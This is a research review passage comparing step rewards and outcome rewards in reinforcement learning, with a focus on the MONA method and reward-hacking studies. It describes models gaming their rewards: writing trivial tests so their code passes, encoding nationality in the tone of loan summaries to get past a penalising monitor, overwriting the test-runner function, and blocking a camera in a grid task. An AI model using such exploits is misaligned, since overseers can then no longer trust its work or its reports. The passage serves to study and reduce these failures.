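Training with step rewards often doesn't isolate the steps like this. PPO, for example, credits each action with the rewards that follow it. An agent can therefore gain by making a later step easier, even if an overseer scores every step.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) includes a coding task that allows an exploit spanning two steps. A language model first writes tests for a programming problem, then writes a program to solve it. A second model scores the tests for correctness, and the program's reward depends on the share of those tests it passes. The test score has a tenth of the weight of the program's reward.

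Suppose thorough tests score 0.95 and the program passes 70% of them, while easy tests score 0.90 and the program passes them all.

| First step | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.095 | 0.70 | 0.795 |
| Easy tests | 0.090 | 1.00 | 1.090 |

Writing easy tests earns more than writing thorough ones if the later reward counts towards the first step. Otherwise, writing thorough tests earns more, but only by 0.005.

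### Training each step on its own

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) does not credit the first step with the later reward. Training is myopic because it treats each step as a complete attempt. After the agent acts, it receives any immediate reward from the task, rᴵ, and an approval reward, rᴬ, from the overseer. The overseer bases this approval on a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what the action leads to.

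For an action aᵢ in state sᵢ, training tries to maximise the expected value of one of these quantities:

| Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|
| r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

Ordinary training with γ set to zero would be equally short-sighted, but it would give the agent no reason to take a step whose benefit comes later. MONA's approval reward supplies that reason, so the agent can still carry out a long plan, provided the overseer approves of each step when the agent takes it.

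Farquhar and colleagues proved that, under MONA's objective, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not any later state or reward, because later rewards don't appear in the objective. Under ordinary training, it has an incentive to influence all of them. An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its current action.

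### Easy tests and loan decisions

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the coding task, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. To leave room for improvement, they told the model it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They ran each method ten times with the same rewards, so the methods differed only in whether the program's reward counted towards the tests.

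After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the input unchanged. It later wrote programs that always returned the same value. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models tried the exploit during training, so MONA did not merely keep the model from finding it.

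In another task, the model had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first summarised the application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

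With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 while incurring almost no penalties. It conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the applicant had very little disposable income. The rewarded decision was to accept the Welsh applicant and reject the English one.

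The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. Swapping the nationalities barely changed its score but sharply lowered the score of the model with ordinary training. The results were similar in all five runs of each method.

A further test showed that the exploit developed in two stages. The model first wrote summaries whose tone would also sway an untrained model, and later wrote summaries that it could interpret better than the untrained model could. Only the later version of the exploit required much coordination between its two steps.

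### Blocking the camera

The third task, Camera Dropbox, uses a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box entering the hole, so the intended behaviour earns the reward for only one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

Here Farquhar and colleagues calculated policies exactly and varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. When it looked one step ahead, as in MONA, it behaved as intended. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera. They also trained neural networks with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released data and adds a test with a learned overseer.

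| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

In a separate experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior. This is good evidence that MONA changes the agent's incentives, not only what it happens to try.

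The ideal approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Without any approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to solve the task at all. An overseer for a real task would know much less, so Heath replaced the ideal approval with trained classifiers. The new approval was the estimated probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour minus the estimated probability that it belonged to the exploit.

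The learned overseer's 0% is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to exploit it. Heath trained for 1,536 steps in this run, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the exploit back. Heath checked the original PPO result using the released data but did not fully repeat the training, so the check is not an independent replication.

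Farquhar and colleagues designed all three tasks to make such exploits likely. They also tried an auction task, expecting ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude. The agents explored collusion but did not settle on it, so MONA had no exploit to prevent.

### Why didn't MONA produce easy tests?

MONA removes the extra reward for writing easy tests, but easy tests can still be correct. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why the agent didn't write easy tests anyway.

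Lindner gave two reasons. If easy and thorough tests scored equally, training would favour neither, and the model would probably keep its initial habit of writing reasonable tests. The scoring model also probably favoured more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. Lindner thinks the second reason mattered more, but the team did not run the experiment with a scorer that judged only correctness.

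In the numerical example above, MONA teaches the model to write thorough tests because they score 0.95 and easy ones 0.90. If both scored 0.90, the outcome would depend on what the model did before training. If easy tests scored slightly higher, MONA would teach the model to write those instead. The overseer must therefore rate preparation for an exploit below honest work, even if it doesn't recognise the exploit. Lindner expects this to be common, since preparing an exploit often looks odd to someone who knows the task.

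### When the forecast is wrong, or too accurate

Filan also raised the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who approves an action after imagining its consequences may imagine them wrongly. Suppose an AI system is writing a book and the overseer judges its opening paragraph. The overseer might approve it because the book seems likely to sell well, without realising that the book will be propaganda. MONA would then reward the first step of a long harmful plan, even though the reward for that step included no later rewards.

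Making the forecast more accurate, the obvious remedy, can make matters worse if the outcome reward itself is wrong. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with the result of letting a frozen model make the decision. The trained model soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because such summaries led the frozen model to decisions that earned more reward. Training was still myopic, but the approval for each summary now depended on the reward for the later decision.

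Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the designer would object to how the model earned it. The overseer would then approve the summary. They therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan makes sense to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out.

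This rules out many ways of producing step rewards automatically. For example, Choudhury's PRM for household tasks and the usual estimates of advantages both rely on the results of finished attempts. Both methods are reasonable if the final check is reliable, but if it can be fooled, they train the step scorer to give high scores to actions that help fool the check. Even a scorer trained only on human judgements can make errors that an agent learns to exploit within a single step.

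### Exploits that fit in one step

MONA offers no protection against an exploit that needs only one step. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that passed its tests without solving the problem, by checking for each test input and returning the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty of 0.002 per character, since such programs are long.

The same penalty probably encouraged the other exploit under ordinary training. Once the model had written a test with an already sorted list, it could leave out the call to the sorting function and save eight characters, reducing the penalty by 0.016. MONA does not credit the first step, writing the test, for this saving.

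Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step exploits are easier to detect because the agent has fewer options and cannot first move into a situation the overseer doesn't understand. How much this helps depends on step size. An overseer can judge one email more easily than a whole software project, but dividing the work into very small steps makes judging it more work and may hide how the steps fit together. The designer has to choose steps that the overseer can evaluate and that are each too small to do unacceptable harm.

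MONA also doesn't rule out multi-step exploits. The overseer may prefer an action for other reasons, even though it sets up an exploit. The exploit then takes only one more step, and training can reward that step directly.

### What makes the proposal safe?

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, questions whether safety comes from the visible steps. Each proposal an agent prints results from thinking that perhaps nobody has inspected. If the agent thinks for five hours and then proposes sending an email, the overseer judges only the email.

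Byrnes examines a version of process supervision from Holden Karnofsky in which safety depends on two other features. The agent cannot affect the outside world while it thinks, and training never passes credit back across an action that has taken effect there. Ordinary training would, for instance, reinforce an agent for gaining money or influence unnoticed and later using it to do better, but the proposed training would not. Byrnes agrees that this solves the narrow problem of accidentally rewarding such behaviour, and later added that MONA is another name for the idea.

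Byrnes doubts that judging each step on its own solves the wider problem of what the agent comes to want. To predict the overseer's approval, an agent may need to predict the consequences of its actions. An agent that cares about those consequences could earn just as much approval as one that cares only about its current step, so training would not distinguish between them, though they might behave very differently in an unfamiliar situation. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes an incentive created by training but does not ensure that the agent has no long-term goals.

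### What the agent gives up

Some performance loss follows directly from MONA's objective. In the two-road example from the earlier discussion of potentials, the safe road gives a reward of 0.6, and the other gives 1 if the agent chooses correctly on its second step. If the overseer expects the agent to choose wrongly there, the overseer values that road at 0, so MONA trains the agent to take the safe road. With ordinary training, the agent could discover the route worth 1.

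Farquhar and colleagues proved that the agent can still improve on its overseer. If approval equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn after each action, perfect training with MONA produces a policy at least as good as the expert's. But they doubt that MONA could produce something like move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first took the move for a blunder, and human overseers would not have approved it in advance.

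Byrnes expects the loss to be much larger, possibly large enough to make a highly capable system useless. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory tempers steel at. The overseer would need to understand much of the design work so far to know whether this helps. Because the agent optimises only for approval, the overseer also has to recognise the useful proposal among perhaps a million that look similar, not just reject bad ones.

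Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge. Byrnes imagines an agent that asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure about a rule. The overseer cannot check whether the agent is really unsure, so training reinforces purchases that look informative to the overseer, whether or not they tell the agent anything new.

Byrnes assumes that future systems will learn somewhat as human brains do and warns that the objections may not apply to language models. An overseer who sees the history of an attempt can also correct some mistakes at the next step. The MONA experiments don't settle the disagreement. Their language-model tasks had only two steps and required little background knowledge, so an overseer could judge each step without redoing a long project. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better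 monitoring first.

### Combining it with outcome rewards

A designer can compromise between MONA and ordinary training by counting rewards for the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. In Camera Dropbox, a somewhat longer horizon helped when the overseer's forecasts were noisy, and over a range of horizons, the agent still did well without blocking the camera. That range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes. On a real task, however, the designer doesn't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

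MONA can also use outcome rewards. In the coding task, the test results trained the model to write programs but did not affect how it wrote tests. By contrast, the methods of Li and Shi and of Wang and colleagues were most robust when an outcome reward influenced every step of an attempt. Sharing the outcome reward across steps makes sense for a Lean proof, because the agent cannot change the proof checker. If the agent writes its own tests or can block the camera, the shared reward gives it a reason to prepare the exploit.

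Separating the steps does not remove the side effects of scoring them. Rewarding or penalising visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

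## Are step rewards exploited more often than outcome rewards?

A fair comparison would use the same model, tasks and algorithm, change only when the rewards arrive, and count the exploits. Published comparisons usually change something else too. Many compare a learned step scorer with an exact check of the final answer, as in the experiments where training on PRM scores collapsed, and many report accuracy without counting exploits. Evidence on how often each type of reward is exploited therefore has to come from partial comparisons and surveys of the rewards people use.

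### Two early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used expert iteration, in which the model writes many attempts and learns to imitate the ones a selection rule keeps. One rule kept solutions with the right final answer. Another kept the full solution rated highest by a scorer trained only on whether final answers were correct. A third used a PRM trained on human labels to choose among 96 versions of each next step, and the model continued from the chosen one.

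The models in the table were first trained on human-written solutions. At test time, a scorer helped choose each model's final answer from 96 attempts.

| What the model learned to imitate | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Also its own solutions with the right answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Also solutions chosen by the outcome-trained scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
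| Also steps chosen by the PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on the PRM's choices did no visible harm, but it worked no better than training on the choices of the outcome-trained scorer. The rates in the last column are imprecise because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and sometimes disagreed. For the PRM version, the rate is 0.5% if both raters had to find a fault and 7.1% if one was enough.

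The gap was larger for models that had not learned from human solutions. Among their solutions with correct final answers, 12.4% contained a faulty step after training on right answers alone, compared with 5.5% after training with the outcome-trained scorer. The paper's summary contrasts the 12.4% with the PRM's 3.8%, but the PRM model had first learned from human solutions. The figure was 3.7% for a model that had also learned from human solutions and was then trained on right answers.

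The outcome-trained scorer did well because it had learned to judge steps. Its ratings agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K, but it fits Jia and colleagues' theorem that data on total rewards can be nearly as informative as data on step rewards.

This was also a weak test of whether the PRM could be exploited. Each candidate step competed only with other versions of the same step, so the model could not accumulate a higher score by writing a longer solution. Uesato and colleagues kept the best of five training rounds, as judged by final answers, which would hide any decline in later rounds.

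*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024) found a much clearer advantage for step labels and is often cited in favour of step rewards. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and three methods each chose one solution per problem. The PRM's choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, the outcome-trained scorer's for 72.4%, and the most common answer for 69.6%.

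Lightman and colleagues state that they kept the model that wrote these solutions fixed, rather than training it against the PRM, and left reinforcement learning for later work. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the result, nevertheless describes the method as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". The labels rewarded correct steps when the PRM was trained, but the 78% measures how well the PRM selects among finished solutions.

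Picking from 1,860 solutions tests a scorer somewhat, since one overrated wrong solution can be picked over all the correct ones. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased, which is a good sign. But the solutions all came from a model that hadn't been trained against the PRM, and reinforcement learning would have changed what it wrote.

The two scorers also learned from different data. The PRM's training set was about a tenth the size of the other scorer's, and Lightman and colleagues had included many wrong solutions that an earlier version of the PRM rated highly. This probably made the PRM less likely to overrate wrong solutions. They therefore repeated the comparison with smaller scorers trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers, and the scorer trained on step labels still chose correct answers more often. These results are strong evidence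 for using step labels to choose answers, but they provide little evidence about how often a policy would exploit the resulting scorer during training.

### Full marks for all tests, or part marks for each

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, come closer to a controlled comparison that counts exploits. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on programming problems. A loophole in the software let the model get full marks for a wrong program by redefining the function that runs the tests. Nobody told the model about the loophole or trained it beforehand to use it.

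The standard reward scheme gave a program the main reward only if it passed every test, while the alternative gave it a share of that reward for each test passed. The exploit became dominant slightly later under the alternative, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the exploit ended up about equally common under both schemes.

The model first discovered the exploit at about the same time under both rewards. The delay came after discovery, because early exploits received a smaller advantage when honest attempts also earned something. Suppose one attempt in a group of four uses the loophole and earns 1. Its advantage under GRPO is about +1.7 if the other three earn nothing. If they earn 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for the tests they pass, its advantage falls to about +1.2, so training still favours the exploit, but less strongly.

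In two runs with part marks, one of which had no loophole to exploit, the model's answers also suddenly grew until they hit the length limit. Wong and colleagues think that on hard problems some partly correct programs received worse advantages than a long useless answer, so training promoted the useless one. Answers grew this way under the all-or-nothing reward only when a monitor was also penalising the model. Because the long answers earned low rewards, the part marks were making learning worse rather than being exploited.

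Part marks for a finished program are still an outcome reward, so the experiment does not test step rewards. Overwriting the tests earns full marks under both rewards, so there was little reason to expect a large difference.

Problem difficulty mattered much more. On problems where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, the exploit took over in all ten runs with the all-or-nothing reward and no monitor. On an easier set, where the model initially succeeded 49% of the time, the exploit took over in six of ten runs. Training those runs for twice as long hardly changed the result.

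### The same failures under outcome rewards

In these runs, an outcome reward led agents to tamper by overwriting the tests every time on the harder problems. Wong and colleagues built two other tasks in which outcome rewards produced failures like those of step rewards.

In one case, the model wrote short biographies of historical figures. The reward combined the number of facts, the share of them that were true, and the quality of the writing. The model learned to add many facts at the expense of accuracy. This resembles padding a solution with extra steps to raise the sum of its step scores, but here the model received a single reward for the finished text.

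In the other, patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. Agreeing with the physician's reference answer earned 1, and agreeing with a mistaken patient earned 0.5. The model learned to agree with patients even when they were wrong. Always agreeing earns 1 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, or 0.75 on average. That is the better choice unless the model can work out the diagnosis more than three-quarters of the time or tell which patients are mistaken. So the behavior may not be a learner failure, even though, as Wong and colleagues point out, correct answers would have earned more.

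Giving a reward only at the end therefore doesn't prevent padding, tampering or settling for a second-best behaviour. It does stop an agent from collecting the same reward twice in one attempt, for example by dropping a key and picking it up again.

### What outcome rewards leave out

The quality of individual steps can also decline under an outcome reward. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a programming task that allows several attempts, rewarding only the result of the whole run. They measured each step's quality by the share of tests its code passed. Over training, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331, while average step quality fell by 0.097.

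Training mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes. When the trained and untrained versions continued from the same half-finished runs, the trained model took the better next step in only 46.8% of cases. That rose to 67.3% when the previous step contained a deliberately inserted error. From those positions, the trained model completed the task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model.

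The agent completes more tasks, so this isn't exploitation. But the outcome reward gives it no reason to avoid a mistake that it can repair later. Such a mistake is harmless when the agent can rerun a program, but serious when it is changing a bank's records. The trained model's lead also shrank, and on some tasks disappeared, when the model had only a few turns.

Step rewards helped with this problem when they were exact. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, Zhu, Jin and colleagues could calculate the best achievable return after every move. Using that return to reward each move made performance much steadier when the agent had few turns. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, had a similar effect. On a tool-calling benchmark without an exact measure of step quality, GiGPO and PPO did no better than ordinary GRPO.

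### Two cases where rewarding the process helped

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that PRMs built for mathematics were poor at evaluating data-analysis agents. They missed code that ran without errors but gave wrong results, and they penalised harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name and correcting it after an error message. With some of these PRMs, choosing among more attempts lowered accuracy. Raising the number of candidate solutions from 4 to 16 reduced the accuracy of the answers chosen by a 7-billion-parameter mathematics PRM from 29.6% to 24.0%, although two larger PRMs improved slightly. This decline happened without any training against the PRM, because the solutions it overrated were already among the model's ordinary attempts.

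Their own scorer, DataPRM, can run code to check a step before rating it. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for a mistake the agent can correct, and 0 for one it cannot. With this scorer, accuracy on the same test rose from 37.1% to 40.9% as the number of candidates increased.

Qiu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, basing half of the reward on the outcome and half on the average step score. The model scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two sets of data-analysis questions, both higher than a version trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only version's training reward stopped improving after about 200 training steps, when its choices had become much less varied.

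If the PRM's score for the last step disagrees with the outcome, the outcome replaces it, which protects the reward well. A failed run always earns less than 0.5, and a successful one always earns more. For example, a failed run of ten steps earns at most 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, even if every step before the last gets full marks, and a successful run of ten steps earns at least 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, even if every step before the last gets zero.

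The agent still has a small incentive to pad failed runs. A failed run with four steps can earn at most 0.375, so adding six harmless steps could raise its reward to 0.45. If every attempt in a group failed, GRPO would magnify that difference. The benchmark results suggest that this incentive did little damage, but Qiu and colleagues did not count exploits. They also gave each run one combined reward, so their training used step scores but did not reward steps individually.

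In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the reward depended on the written reasoning. They trained a very small model, with 107 million parameters, on artificial stories about objects changing hands and family relationships. A right answer earned 1 − λ, plus λ if the written reasoning completely matched the reference solution, and a wrong answer earned nothing. They tried six values of λ from 0 to 1 on two mixtures of training problems.

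Training with a pure outcome reward (λ = 0) made the model worse at inferring a missing event from its consequences. Setting λ to 0.2 was enough to restore its performance. On problems that required following events forwards, the gains were largest at λ = 0.8.

However, the measure of success favours this process reward. An answer counted as correct only if the reasoning also matched the reference, so a model that reached right answers by different reasoning would appear to get worse. Zhu, Liu and colleagues also ran each setting only once. A model has almost no room to exploit a reward that requires both the right answer and a complete match with the reference, so the experiment shows a benefit of rewarding the process where exploitation is unusually difficult.

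### How common are flawed rewards?

Comparisons like these cover only a few language-model tasks, but engineers have trained simulated robots and vehicles on hand-written dense rewards for decades. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined such rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They included every relevant paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues, so their survey is more useful for estimating how often such rewards fail than a collection of failures.

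At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded how the car drove as well as the results. Some rewarded it for staying near the centre of its lane, others for overtaking, keeping its lane or steering straight. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used this kind of reward shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true objective or discussed a guarantee such as the one for potential-based shaping.

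For nine papers, Knox and colleagues could calculate the return for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for one that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the crash had the higher return.

They also calculated how safely a car would have to drive to score higher under each reward than by staying parked. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 1 per kilometre and a crash subtracts 10. A crash halfway then scores 5 − 10 = −5, a completed trip scores 10, and staying parked scores 0. Driving breaks even when one trip in three succeeds, because 10/3 − 5 × 2/3 = 0, and this works out to one crash every 10 kilometres. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would break even for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, to which real safety standards do not apply.

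Although the rewards were wrong in an important respect, Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic exploits in the trained cars. A reward that ranks crashing above staying parked can still give its highest return to a safe, completed trip. If the crash penalty in the example above were only 4, crashing halfway would earn 1, staying parked 0 and completing the trip 10. A car that learns to complete the trip safely then never has to choose between crashing and staying parked. Knox and colleagues did find a milder exploit in one paper, where the cars failed to take the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

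They suggest another explanation for the lack of disasters. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards used trial and error, training an agent, looking at what it did, and adjusting the reward until they were satisfied. A team that saw its car driving in circles would have changed the reward before publishing.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, agrees that researchers pay too little attention to reward design. It warns that poorly defined rewards can lead to unsafe driving, but does not report how often this happens. Based on informal conversations with researchers, Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error is just as common in other fields.

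### What gets published

Published evidence is biased in favour of dense rewards, because teams design these rewards by trial and error and rarely publish the versions they discard. Those versions might show a high rate of exploitation. Reporting only the best stage of training has a similar effect, since it leaves out any later collapse.

Collections of exploits make exploitation look more common than it is, because they include memorable failures, such as an agent that sails a boat in circles, and leave out ordinary successes, such as a robot that learns to open a drawer with a dense reward. Estimating how often exploits occur also requires counting the training runs without one. Many experiments, including those of Wong and colleagues, cannot provide that rate either, because researchers designed them to produce exploits.

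Both distortions also affect outcome rewards, so it is hard to say which kind of reward looks worse than it is. A better estimate would need records of every reward that a group of teams tried, including those they abandoned, and a separate measure of success for each.

### Do more capable agents exploit more?

Even an accurate exploitation rate for today's agents might not hold for stronger ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game. They varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and, in some settings, also the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its information. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly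 once the network passed a certain size.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Those with larger networks stopped their own cars on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to brake. This earned more reward, even though the stopped cars never arrived. For example, if 19 cars travel at 25 metres per second and one stands still, the average speed is 23.75, but if that car merges and all 20 slow to 22, the average is 22.

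More capable agents sometimes earned more of the true reward. In the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. More capable agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised their scores. In another version of the game, the true reward rose early in training and then fell, so a short test would have missed the problem with the training reward.

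Agents in these settings received rewards throughout a run, but the faults were in what the rewards measured. A single reward for average speed at the end would also have favoured the stopped car. The experiments therefore support the view that better optimisers do more harm when the policy that earns the most reward is the wrong one, whether or not the reward is dense.

Ability can help an agent find an exploit, but it can also make the exploit unnecessary. On the easier problems in Wong and colleagues' results, a correct program earned as much as an overwritten test, so a model that could solve more problems had less to gain from overwriting tests. In Island Navigation, Çağatan and Zhao's larger language models reached the goal, while most of the smaller ones failed.

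The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues saw are a problem for teams that design rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues suspect that such teams usually test candidate rewards in short runs and then train the final agent for longer. A reward can work in every short run and fail only in the longer final run, or only with a larger model.
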